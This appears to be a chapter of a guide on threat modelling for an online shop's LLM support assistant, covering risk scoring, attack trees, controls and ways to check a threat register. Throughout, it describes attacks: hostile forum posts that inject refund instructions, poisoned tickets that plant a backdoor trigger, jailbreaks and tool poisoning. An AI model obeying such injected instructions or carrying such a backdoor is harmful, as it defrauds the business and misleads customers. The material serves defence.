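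The scores also don't show how often an attack works. After fixes to a test chatbot cut the success rate of attacks from 80 to 15 percent, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz lowered the likelihood rating from 4 to 2 and the risk score from 20 to 10. The scores only rank threats, so half the score need not mean half the harm. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that the scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgement, so two analysts may rate the same threat differently.

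### CVSS and AIVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a software flaw a score from 0 to 10. The scorer answers fixed questions, such as whether an attacker needs an account and whether the harm to confidentiality is high, low or none. Two people who agree on the answers get the same score, which makes CVSS more consistent than a matrix. But the questions suit a flaw that works every time someone exploits it correctly. The answers would be much the same for a model that obeys a hostile post 1 percent of the time and one that obeys it half the time. The score also leaves out how hard the flaw is to fix, and fixing a model may mean retraining it.

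OWASP has built the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) on top of CVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the current draft in March. The scorer gives an agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten properties, including its autonomy, its tools and its memory between sessions. With F as the sum of the ten marks,

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × T

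AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × M.

T is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown that it can be exploited, and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. M is 1 if controls are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong and tested.

In one of OWASP's examples, a disgruntled employee poisons the text that a company's agent searches. The CVSS score is 5.8 and F is 7.5, so the uplift is 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97 ≈ 3.1 and the final score is 8.9, which raises the flaw from medium to high severity. One of the ten marks is doubtful. The agent gets a full 1 for modifying itself, but the scale reserves that mark for agents that can change their tools or control flow, or write and run code, and this agent only retrieves poisoned text. With a 0 for that mark, the final score would be 8.4.

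The same flaw in the shop's assistant scores lower. A reasonable scorer might give it 1 each for autonomy and acting on plain language, 0.5 each for five other properties, and 0 for the remaining three. That makes F 4.5 and the score 7.6, or 5.1 with strong controls. Cutting the refund limit from $50 to $10 would change none of the ten marks, so the score would probably stay the same.

The AIVSS scores also bunch together near the top of the scale. OWASP's first eight worked examples have CVSS scores from 5.8 to 9.4, but their AIVSS scores all fall between 8.9 and 10.0, and seven count as critical. OWASP tells users not to average scores and to treat differences within a severity band as meaningless, so a team with seven critical findings can't use the scores to rank them. Strong controls lower a score by a third at most. OWASP calls that limit provisional, but for now a check that makes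 an attack impossible lowers the score no more than a good filter does.

The ten marks may be more useful than the total. OWASP advises teams to restrict what the agent can do when the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, because patching the underlying flaw won't reduce the risk much. This advice suits an assistant with a refund tool.

AI developers are working on a similar scale for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to drop its safety rules. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading each jailbreak by the capability it gives the attacker, its scope and how easy it is to use. These grades could help a model's developer decide what to fix first, but they wouldn't measure how much money the shop could lose.

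### Expected loss

A shop can also estimate its loss in dollars:

loss per year = attacks per year × chance that an attack succeeds × cost of a success.

The formula can account for a model that fails only some of the time, because the failure rate is one of its terms. For AI, the number of attacks is the hardest term to estimate. Suppose it would cost the shop $20,000 to recover from poisoned tickets, including retraining the model, finding the tickets and refunding customers who relied on a false returns policy. The average loss would be $4,000 a year if an attack succeeded every 5 years and $200 a year if one succeeded every 100 years, and nobody at the shop has evidence for choosing between these rates.

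The team can instead work out how often an attack would have to happen for a control to pay for itself. Reading 500 tickets a quarter takes about 33 hours a year, or $1,000 at $30 an hour. If the reader recognises one bad ticket in five, the review has a 39 percent chance of catching an attack that uses 250 tickets. It then saves an average of 0.39 × $20,000 = $7,800 per attack that would otherwise have worked, and pays for itself if there are more than

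1,000 / 7,800 ≈ 0.13

such attacks a year, or about one every eight years. The team still has to make a judgement, but it is a much easier one than naming a frequency.

### How much access real attackers have

Academic papers on poisoning can distort a likelihood rating because they often assume an attacker has more access than most companies allow. Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). Only 6.6 percent said that outsiders could access their training data. A backdoor attack also requires sending inputs to the model, and 4.7 percent allowed outsiders to do both. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers covered by an earlier review, the attacker changed 10 to 30 percent of the training data, and in the other three the attacker changed more.

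Souly and colleagues later found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training set, at least for simple backdoors. At 5 tickets per account, an attacker needs only 50 accounts to submit the planning figure of 250 tickets, so the survey's comparison is less reassuring now than it was in 2023. Poisoning 10 percent of the shop's fine-tuning set would take 5,000 tickets and 1,000 accounts. The team could rate this threat very low if those papers described the least an attacker needs.

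The 6.6 percent may also leave out companies like the shop. Grosse and colleagues counted clients' access as access within the company, separate from access by third parties or the public. A shop whose customers write the tickets could therefore truthfully answer that no third party can touch its training data. At least 42 percent of the companies that kept outsiders away from their training data still took some of it from public sources. Almost half of all respondents fine-tuned models made by someone else, as the shop does, so an attacker who tampered with the original model would not need access to their data.

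Prompt attacks need less access. About 40 percent of respondents let outsiders send inputs to their model. Roughly 16 percent allowed fewer than 100 queries, and a similar share allowed any number. Only 4.8 percent allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that attacks needed in 8 of 11 research papers on fooling a model using its outputs.

Three quarters of the companies were headquartered in North America or Europe, and the researchers left out people who only used products such as ChatGPT. The answers also date from before many companies opened a chatbot to the public. The shop can get better figures from its own map by asking who can write to the training set, how much one person can contribute to it and how many messages an account can send.

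### Multiplying along a path

An attack tree can include probabilities as well as the costs that the clinic used. The attacker needs every step on a path, so the team multiplies the probabilities of the steps to get the probability that the path succeeds. If the attacker needs only one of several paths, the team multiplies the probabilities that each path fails and subtracts the result from one to get the probability that at least one succeeds.

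Suppose an attacker wants a refund that the shop's rules should block, and the team makes these estimates for one quarter. The figures are invented, and the chance of each step assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Path | Steps and their chances | Chance of the whole path |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post, in another customer's conversation | The post reaches the index (0.5), the model follows it at least once (0.8), a bug defeats the ownership check (0.05) | 0.02 |
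| The attacker's own chat | She persuades the assistant (0.8), the refund service accepts a false reason (0.1) | 0.08 |
| Poisoned tickets | Enough bad tickets reach the set (0.2), reviewers miss them (0.6), the model learns the trigger (0.5), the refund service accepts a false reason (0.1) | 0.006 |

The chance that at least one path works is

1 − (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.08) × (1 − 0.006) ≈ 0.10.

Without the ownership check, the forum path would have a 40 percent chance and the total would be 45 percent. If better ticket review halved the chance of the poisoning path, the total would still be about 10 percent. Halving the chance that the refund service accepts a false reason would lower the total to about 6 percent, because two paths depend on that step.

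The formula for alternatives assumes that the paths succeed or fail independently, but two of these share a step. If the refund service has one bug that either exists or doesn't, the attacker's chat and the poisoned tickets will tend to succeed or fail together. The chance that at least one of them works is then 8.1 percent instead of 8.6, so the shared step makes little difference.

Ignoring dependence is more dangerous between steps on the same attack path. Suppose a filter misses 10 percent of hostile posts and the model obeys 10 percent of the hostile posts it sees. Multiplying the two rates gives a 1 percent chance that a hostile post succeeds. But if the filter and the model learned from similar examples, they may fail on the same posts, and up to 10 percent could succeed. The team should measure how often the model obeys posts that the filter missed, and use that rate for the second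 step.

### Ten tries at the same target

An attacker who fails can usually try again. As with the ten injection attempts against Maloyan's defences, the chance that at least one of n independent tries succeeds, if each has probability p, is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

After their fixes, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz reached an attack success rate of 15 percent. At that rate, the chance that at least one of ten independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80. Their likelihood rating of 2 out of 5 makes sense for a single attempt but looks too low for a public chat box. If the shop halves the rate to 7.5 percent, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is still 54 percent.

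The answer changes a lot if the tries are not independent. If the model always reacts the same way to the same text, an attacker who keeps sending that text has only a 15 percent chance in total. If she instead learns from each failure, so that her chance starts at 15 percent and rises by 5 points with each try, she succeeds within ten tries about 99 percent of the time.

On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers beat Claude Opus 5 with probability 0.4 percent in one attempt and 4.8 percent within fifteen. Independent attempts would have given about 5.8 percent within fifteen, so some targets were probably consistently harder than others. Those attacks were fixed in advance, but in the *BrowseSafe++* tests, success rates rose steeply once attackers could revise their attacks. The team should therefore treat an estimate that assumes independent attempts as a rough guide and expect a patient attacker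 to succeed more often.

If the attacker stops after one successful refund, lowering the refund limit from $50 to $10 cuts the average loss by 80 percent, whatever her success rate. With ten tries at a 15 percent success rate, the shop loses $40 on average at the $50 limit and $8 at the $10 limit. Halving the success rate instead, with the limit still at $50, lowers the loss to $27. The shop also needs to limit how often an account can get a refund, or the attacker will ask for five $10 refunds.

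The lower limit also means more work for employees. If 300 of the shop's 400 daily refunds are for more than $10 and each takes an employee two minutes, that is ten hours of work a day. The shop could keep the $50 limit for refunds supported by a warehouse or courier record, and let the assistant pay only up to $10 when it has just the customer's word.

### Remove, reduce, transfer or accept

Removing a feature is the only response that ends a threat without depending on how well the model behaves. For example, the shop could stop fine-tuning on tickets. To decide, the team can test the fine-tuned model and the original on the same questions. If fine-tuning lets the assistant resolve 2 percent more conversations, staff handle 400 fewer a day. At five minutes each, that saves $1,000 a day, far more than any of the estimates for poisoning, so the shop should keep fine-tuning. Forum search may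 not be worth keeping. If the help pages already answer nearly all the same questions, dropping the forum sacrifices little and closes a path that any stranger can use.

A control can reduce either the likelihood of an attack or the harm it does. Filters, ticket review and a more resistant model lower the likelihood. Refund limits and spending caps lower the harm, and they keep working when a new model has a different failure rate, so the team should normally build them first. Limits don't work for every threat, though. They can't undo the leak of an address, for example.

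To transfer a risk, the shop can buy insurance or agree with a supplier on who pays if something goes wrong. This transfers little besides the financial loss, because customers will still blame the shop for a wrong answer. Insurers have few past losses from poisoning to base a price on, so they may exclude such losses or charge heavily to cover them. The shop should read the exclusions and check what records a claim would require.

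Accepting a risk means leaving it in place on purpose. Kressel and colleagues list acceptance and ignoring as separate ways of dealing with residual risk, the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its controls. In practice the difference is a written record. Under practice PW.1, Booth and colleagues expect a team to justify relaxing or waiving any security requirement. The person who signs the record should control the budget that would pay for the loss, and the record should include a review date.

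### Three completed entries

The threat register collects these decisions. The shop treats a loss above $10,000 as high and uses NIST's matrix. The ratings describe the system before the new controls.

| Threat and OWASP category | Path | Rating and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned tickets, LLM05:2026 Data and Model Poisoning | A customer with many accounts files 250 tickets that teach a false returns policy or a secret phrase. The quarterly fine-tuning builds them into the weights. | **Moderate.** Low likelihood, because the attack takes months and many accounts. High impact, at about $20,000. The matrix gives low, but the team raised it because the likelihood is a guess. |
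| Hostile forum post, LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection, leading to LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency | A stranger's post reaches 1,000 conversations a day and tells the assistant to refund her order. | **High.** Very high likelihood, because anyone can register and post. High impact, at $500 a day, or $15,000 if nobody notices for a month. |
| Runaway cost, LLM06:2026 Unbounded Consumption | One account sends long requests that keep the model working through many steps. | **Moderate.** Moderate likelihood, because attackers gain nothing but accidents also happen. High impact, since 1,000 such requests a day at $10 each cost $20,000 over a weekend. |

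The rest of each entry says what the shop will do.

| Threat | Response | Test | Owner | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned tickets | Reduce: at most 5 tickets per paying account, review of 500 tickets, and a kept copy of earlier versions | File 50 tickets from a dummy account and check that no more than 5 reach the set | Engineer who runs the fine-tuning | A backdoor whose trigger nobody has tried. Head of support accepts it until the next update. |
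| Hostile forum post | Reduce: refunds only on the customer's own orders, with a supporting record or up to $10 without one | Plant a harmless post that asks for a refund on a dummy customer's order and check that the service refuses | Developer of the refund service | False claims from an attacker's own account, and false information in answers |
| Runaway cost | Reduce: five steps per request, a daily allowance per account and a total cap of $660 a day | Send a request that reaches every limit and check that it costs about 18 cents | Operations manager | Up to $440 of extra spending a day, and new visitors locked out. Finance manager accepts it. |

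The forum post comes first because it has the highest rating and is the easiest to fix. The order of work needn't follow the ratings exactly. Limiting tickets per account might take a developer one day, so it makes sense to do that before building a harder control for a threat with the same rating.

Every entry has one named owner, since nobody tends to take responsibility for a threat assigned to "the AI team". The remaining risk of poisoning deserves the most suspicion. Kressel and colleagues point out that attackers can poison a model in so many ways that an attack may go undetected even with careful monitoring and testing. A quarter without signs of poisoning is therefore weak evidence for lowering the rating.

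### When a person has to approve

Under PW.1.1, Booth and colleagues advise keeping a person involved in significant security decisions. For the shop, these are password resets, changes of delivery address and refunds with no supporting record. For development, they similarly suggest under task PO.4.1 requiring human approval for security checks beyond a risk-based threshold. The shop might release a retrained model automatically if all its test answers match the old ones, and ask a person to approve it if any answer about refunds has changed.

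Sometimes an automated process is a better replacement for the model than a person. For a password reset, the shop can send a link to the customer's registered email address, which needs no judgement. The assistant can explain the process without being able to start it. This leaves staff free for decisions that need judgement, such as whether a lamp really arrived broken.

Human reviewers also make mistakes, and approval fatigue probably makes those mistakes more frequent over time. Suppose 60 refund claims a day have no supporting record, and one of them is fraudulent. The reviewer sees 59 good claims for every bad one and learns that approving is nearly always right. Kressel and colleagues reproduce a NIST list of AI risks that includes automation bias, the tendency to trust what a machine suggests. An assistant that has followed a hostile instruction may also write a convincing case for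 the refund. The approval screen should therefore show the warehouse and courier records first, and the assistant's explanation last or not at all.

At $30 an hour, two hours of review cost the shop $60 a day. If the reviewer catches 80 percent of false claims, the review pays for itself at 1.5 false $50 claims a day. If habit has lowered the catch rate to 20 percent, it takes six such claims a day. The shop should keep some review in either case, because without it a hundred accounts could take $5,000 a day.

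The shop can test how attentive its reviewers are by adding ten invented claims a week that they should refuse and counting how many they approve. If they approve more than a few, sending them fewer claims will probably help more than another training session. The assistant could pay the smallest claims without review, and two people could split the rest. Asking a second person to approve every claim is less useful than it sounds, because each reviewer may rely on the other to read it.

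### Stopping a model or rolling it back

Sometimes a threat gets through and the shop has to act before it understands what happened. Task RV.2.2 in SP 800-218A covers these responses and first recommends considering the time and expense of rebuilding a model. The shop can fine-tune a new version in a few days, so retraining is a realistic answer to poisoned tickets. A company that has trained a large model from scratch might need months and a lot of money to do the same, and would have to rely on controls outside the model in the meantime.

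Rolling back to an earlier version helps against poisoned tickets if that version is clean. It does nothing about a hostile forum post, because the old model reads the same post, and it may be easier to fool. The shop therefore needs different actions for different signs of trouble:

| Sign | Action | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Two customers get the same false answer, and the previous version does not give it | Restore the previous version | Slightly weaker answers |
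| Refunds without a supporting record double in a day | Switch off the refund tool | Staff handle 400 refunds a day, about 13 hours of work |
| One customer sees another's address | Stop the assistant | Nobody gets an automatic answer |

A team that waits for proof will often wait too long. Suppose the previous version costs the shop $300 a day in weaker answers and a poisoned one would cost $2,000 a day. Rolling back is then the better choice whenever the chance of poisoning is above

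300 / 2,000 = 0.15.

A reasonable suspicion is enough, and the shop can restore the new version if the suspicion proves wrong.

The shop needs much stronger reasons to stop the assistant completely, because staff can't replace it for more than an hour or two. At five minutes each, the 20,000 daily conversations would take about 1,670 hours, the work of more than 200 people. While the assistant is off, the shop needs a plain version of the service with searchable help pages, an order-tracking page and a contact form, and staff can answer the urgent messages first.

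Booth and colleagues include a version's components when they discuss returning to it. For the shop, those are the system prompt, the search index, the filter and the settings. If the team restores only the weights, last quarter's model will run with this quarter's prompt and refund tool, an untested combination. The team should store each release as a complete set and practise restoring one before it needs to.

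## Checking the threat model and keeping it up to date

The register covers Shostack's first three questions, which leaves the fourth, "Did we do a good job?" That question is hard to answer because the team can count the threats it wrote down but not the ones it never thought of. Researchers avoid this problem by testing a method on a system for which they already have a list of threats, then counting how many it finds. Their results suggest what the shop's threat model probably lacks.

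### What people overlook

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015) had 57 master's students use STRIDE over three years for *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*. The main figures come from the first two years, when ten teams analysed a newspaper publisher's system. The researchers worked out which threats in Microsoft's catalogue applied to the system and marked each team's report against them. On average, a team listed 21.1 correct threats and 4.9 wrong ones, and overlooked 38.7. About four in five of the threats on a typical list were right, but the list included only about a third of the threats that applied.

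One of the teams found 53 of 55 threats, while another found 8 of 60. Teams that spent more hours did not reliably find more threats. Finding a correct threat took 33 minutes of work on average, or about twice that including the write-up.

These were students, but they had more training than most practitioners at Microsoft reportedly got. The marking also gave no credit for threats outside Microsoft's catalogue, which predates language models. The main lesson for the shop is that a reviewer should spend most of her time looking for missing threats, because the ones teams list are already mostly correct.

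### Methods designed for AI

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues examined whether methods designed for AI do better. Their literature search returned 337 papers, and eight of these described a suitable method. They chose three:

- the AI-as-a-Service framework, which lists STRIDE threats for a system's data, models, environment and processes;
- ADMIn, which starts from attacks on datasets, models and inputs;
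- ThreatFinderAI, the drawing tool that looks up threats to AI assets in public catalogues.

They applied all three methods to one company's reporting system, which uses language models hosted by a supplier to read customers' emails and PDF attachments and write market reports. They looked only at the parts that use AI and matched the threats found with each method to OWASP's 2025 list.

| OWASP 2025 category | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
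|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Found | Found | Found |
| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Unbounded consumption (denial of service) | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply chain | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Improper output handling | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Excessive agency | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| System prompt leakage | Missed | Missed | Missed |
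| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The tenth category, vector and embedding weaknesses, did not apply to this system, so even the best methods found only four of the nine that did. In the shop, the gaps would include the downloaded model, the ticket screen and the refund tool. The hostile forum post, the highest-rated threat in the shop's register, combines prompt injection with excessive agency. Two of the methods would have found only one of these, and the third neither.

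The agreement on poisoning is weaker than it looks. The company doesn't develop its own models, and the researchers counted manipulated data that enters the running system as poisoning. The shop would classify that data as hostile input, because deleting it stops the harm. The AI-as-a-Service framework doesn't name data poisoning, and the researchers reached it through STRIDE's tampering category. An engineer who reads "tampering" might respond by encrypting the connection, which wouldn't stop a hostile email from a genuine customer.

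Seven of the company's developers then rated the methods. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven questions, including the effort it would take to use regularly. All three methods scored lowest on threats that involve people's behaviour. The developers wanted templates, a short training session and a connection to their ticketing system. But they had only read a report on the methods, not used them, so their ratings of effort are guesses.

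Testing the methods on one system is not enough to rank them. The researchers also matched the results to the OWASP categories themselves and left a category blank when they were unsure, which could make coverage look worse than it was. The evidence for the gaps is stronger than the evidence for the ranking. For example, none of the methods has a catalogue of supply-chain threats, so they would probably miss those threats in other systems too. A team that uses one of these methods should still go through the OWASP list.

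### Adapting STRIDE

Two separate methods are called STRIDE-AI. Lara Mauri and Ernesto Damiani published one in 2021 for machine learning in general. As Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues describe this method, the analyst lists the AI assets from data collection to deployment, identifies how each could fail, and derives threats from the security property that each failure would break.

STRIDE-AI (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026), whose risk scores came up when the shop rated its threats, is a six-phase security assessment that gives each letter of STRIDE a new meaning for AI. Elevation of privilege, for example, becomes getting a model to drop its safety rules.

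The fall in attack success from 80 to 15 percent comes from the 2026 method. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested one chatbot, built on the small open-weight model Llama-3-8b, in an isolated environment. They ran 50 hostile prompts three times each, then stripped formatting code from the documents the chatbot retrieved, put markers around customers' emails, and tested again. Success fell from 75 to 10 percent for instructions hidden in retrieved documents, and from 90 to 20 percent for instructions split into pieces. These percentages must be rounded, because 30 runs per type of attack can't produce exactly 75 percent.

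The paper doesn't report trying new attacks designed to get around the fixes, and no second team assessed the same chatbot without STRIDE-AI. The experiment therefore shows that two fixes helped one chatbot, but it provides little evidence about whether STRIDE-AI finds threats that another method would miss.

Huang and colleagues applied ordinary STRIDE to the Model Context Protocol and listed 57 threats across five components. Of these, 22 were tampering, 16 were information disclosure and only one was repudiation, for missing or weak logs on a tool's server. The researchers took most of the threats from published lists and then labelled them with STRIDE, so the low repudiation count may reflect what the lists' compilers had in mind rather than how the protocol works. Tool calls do raise questions about who did what. If a customer denies confirming a refund, for instance, the shop needs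 a record of whether she or the model requested it. The shop can count its own entries by STRIDE letter and recheck any letter with very few.

The researchers also scored each threat out of 50 by adding five marks, based partly on their own judgement, for damage, reproducibility, ease of attack, number of users affected and ease of discovery. Prompt injection scored 50, and tool poisoning, which hides instructions in a tool's description, scored 46.5. The researchers then tested tool poisoning on seven real programs. This is a better check than another round of scoring, though it could confirm only the threat they chose to test.

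### Threat models written by language models

Some products now draft the threat model, such as OpenAI's Codex Security, which produces one from a company's code and uses it to guide later scans for flaws. OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* tells users to edit this draft first if the findings seem off. This is good advice because a draft based on code can contain only what the code reveals. It would not show that the shop's staff tend to mark a ticket "resolved" when a customer thanks them. An error in the draft could also steer every later scan away from the part that needs attention.

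*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful measurement for the shop. The researchers tested tools on two practice applications that developers had deliberately filled with security flaws, one of them a bank with an AI customer-support feature. They gave the tools descriptions and diagrams but not the list of flaws. ThreMoLIA, the researchers' own tool, which used GPT-5, covered 65 of the 70 known flaws. Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which follows STRIDE and does not use a language model, covered 39 and missed all 10 flaws in the AI support feature. ThreMoLIA found all 10 with its best settings.

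ThreMoLIA's best result, 65, combines two runs on the bank. With only the basic input, the tool covered 53. The score has no penalty for irrelevant threats, so a tool that listed every imaginable threat would do well. GPT-5's training data may have included both applications, since they are public, although the researchers renamed them to reduce that risk.

LLM tools look worse when compared with human experts. Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of novices and experts on two systems that use biometric login. The tools were particularly weak at identifying the threats that experts had found. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested three models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models found plausible threats that were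 missing from the list, but their work lacked the depth and reliability of experts' work. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, had eight models sort 5G security threats into the STRIDE categories, in 52 configurations. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently, and not well enough to rely on. Models newer than GPT-5 are now available and would probably score higher on all these tests.

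Researchers have more trouble measuring how often these tools invent threats. *ThreatForest* (2026) presents a tool that generates attack trees, which a panel of language models then scores. Its developers did not measure how often the tool made up attack steps, and they warn that the panel may share the generator's blind spots. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat* (2024) describes a pilot in which 41 participants judged whether proposed threats were real. Those with advice from a language model accepted more false threats. All 21 of them followed the first advice they got. Only 2 of the 21 had any hands-on security experience, which could explain part of the difference.

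The shop should therefore write its own list before asking a model for one. It can then ask someone who knows the system to check each threat the model adds.

### A reviewer, a test and a comparison with incidents

Task PW.2.1 of NIST's SP 800-218A, which Booth and colleagues rate as High priority, calls for an independent reviewer as well as automated checks. The reviewer should use the diagram to write her own list of threats before she sees the register, because reading it first would lead her towards the threats already in it.

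Comparing the two lists also gives a rough estimate of what both missed, using a method that biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose the team lists 20 threats, the reviewer lists 15, and 10 are on both lists. The reviewer found half of the team's threats. If she also found half of all the threats there are, the total is

20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together they found 25, so about 5 are still missing.

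The estimate is too low if both people tend to overlook the same things. The results of Adamov and colleagues show how large this error can be. Two of ThreMoLIA's runs on the bank covered 54 and 52 flaws, and the merged result covered 58. If merging simply pooled the runs, 48 flaws were in both, and the formula gives

54 × 52 / 48 = 58.5.

That would mean the two runs had found almost everything, but the bank had 63 known flaws. Two runs of one tool largely miss the same flaws, and two security engineers with the same training may do the same. The shop could pair an outside security specialist with someone from customer support, who knows how people cheat on refunds.

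The automated part of PW.2.1 can be a short script that checks that every tool the live assistant can call is on the diagram and blocks the release if one is missing.

The next check is whether the test behind each row of the register works. The team can switch off the control in a test copy of the system and rerun the test. With the ownership check off, for example, the refund requested in the planted forum post should go through. If the test still reports a refusal, it isn't testing the ownership check.

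Tests of a model's behaviour also need many more runs than tests of ordinary code. If 100 hostile posts in a row fail to fool the model, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 percent, because at that rate 100 failures in a row happen about one time in twenty:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

If the search returned such a post in 1,000 conversations a day, a 3 percent rate would mean 30 successes a day. The refund service applies a fixed rule, so a few runs are enough to test it. The register should show which kind of test each row has.

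The third check is to review incidents. Booth and colleagues recommend watching vulnerability and incident databases for problems with AI. For each relevant incident, at the shop or elsewhere, the team can check whether the register already listed the threat, whether the rating was about right and whether the control worked. After EchoLeak, for example, the team would have looked for any place where the assistant's text could make a browser fetch an address. Threats missing from the register deserve the most attention, and the team should find out why they were missing. If the diagram lacked an arrow, the team has to add it and look for other threats along that path. If an assumption was wrong, the team should check which other rows depend on it.

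More analysis does not help when a threat is already in the register and nobody has acted on it. For *Threat modeling in Dutch organizations*, Sion, Verreydt and Yskout (2023) interviewed 13 practitioners at seven organisations. They learned that penetration tests, in which a company pays people to attack its own systems, tend to turn up threats that the team had already identified but not fixed.

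### What should reopen the threat model

NIST recommends retesting a model when developers retrain it or add new data sources (PW.8.2, R2), but only suggests periodic updates to the threat analysis (PW.1.1, C1). The shop needs both, since old tests cover only the threats the team already knew about. Neither item lists new tools or new editions of the OWASP list as reasons to update or retest, so the shop has to add those itself.

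| Event | What the shop reopens |
|---|---|
| New version of the base model | Every rating that depends on a measured failure rate, and the assumption that nobody planted a backdoor |
| Quarterly retraining | The poisoned-tickets entry and all tests of the model's answers |
| New data source | The diagram, who can write to the source, and the poisoning, hostile-content and cost threats that enter there |
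| New tool | What the tool can do, whose permissions it uses, and who wrote the text it returns |
| New OWASP edition | Category names and years in the register, and any category whose scope has grown |

A new OWASP rank alone is no reason to change a rating.

The shop can update its threat model without starting again. Its diagram has eight trust boundaries, including the one it added for the staff screen, so checking each against the ten OWASP entries takes 80 questions. A new tool mostly affects the boundary between the model and its tools, which takes 10. A developer can answer those in the meeting where the team decides to add the tool, whereas the team is likely to postpone a day-long review.

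The reminder works best where people make the change. The shop could use its release form to check whether a release adds a model, a tool or a data source, and require a link to the updated row if it does. The people Sion and colleagues interviewed saw similar potential in automated reminders within their development tools.

Other companies can also change the system without going through the release form. A courier might rewrite the description of its tracking tool, or a hosting company might replace a model under the same name. The shop can store a hash of each tool description and get an alert when one changes, and it can ask suppliers for fixed model versions. Slow changes don't trigger any alert. If the assistant's traffic doubles over a year, the $660 spending cap falls from three times the normal cost to one and a half times. A full review once a year should catch these changes.

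### Threat models that exist only on paper

Most organisations in the study by Sion and colleagues had no strict process for following up on threats. Their architecture diagrams were often out of date or missing. Many interviewees opposed making threat modelling compulsory because they expected developers to treat it as a formality. One feared that people would stop writing things down.

The interviewees also tended to value the discussion more than the document. That makes sense for a small team that stays together, since everyone remembers what they decided. Relying on memory is riskier for a model that the shop retrains every quarter, because an engineer who joins next year will need to know why the team trusted the base model. The study is small, and its interviews ran from August 2022 to February 2023, before many companies had chatbots to analyse. Its findings on follow-up probably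 still apply because they concern habits more than technology.

A threat model that nobody uses is fairly easy to recognise. The diagram lacks the newest tool. Every row has the same date, usually just before the launch, and nobody has changed a rating since. Some owners have left the company. Accepted risks have no review date, and tickets for other risks stay open release after release or close without any change to the code.

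Generic entries are another warning sign. "Prompt injection: mitigated by filter" would fit almost any company, because it names no entry point, component or test. A language model can now produce pages of such entries in a minute, so a long register is no longer evidence of much work.

A manager can check the threat model in 15 minutes by picking two rows at random and asking their owners to run the tests. She can also ask the developers which design decision the threat model last changed. If they can't name one from the past year, the team should delete the generic entries, keep the rows with working tests, and go through the diagram again with the people currently changing the system.
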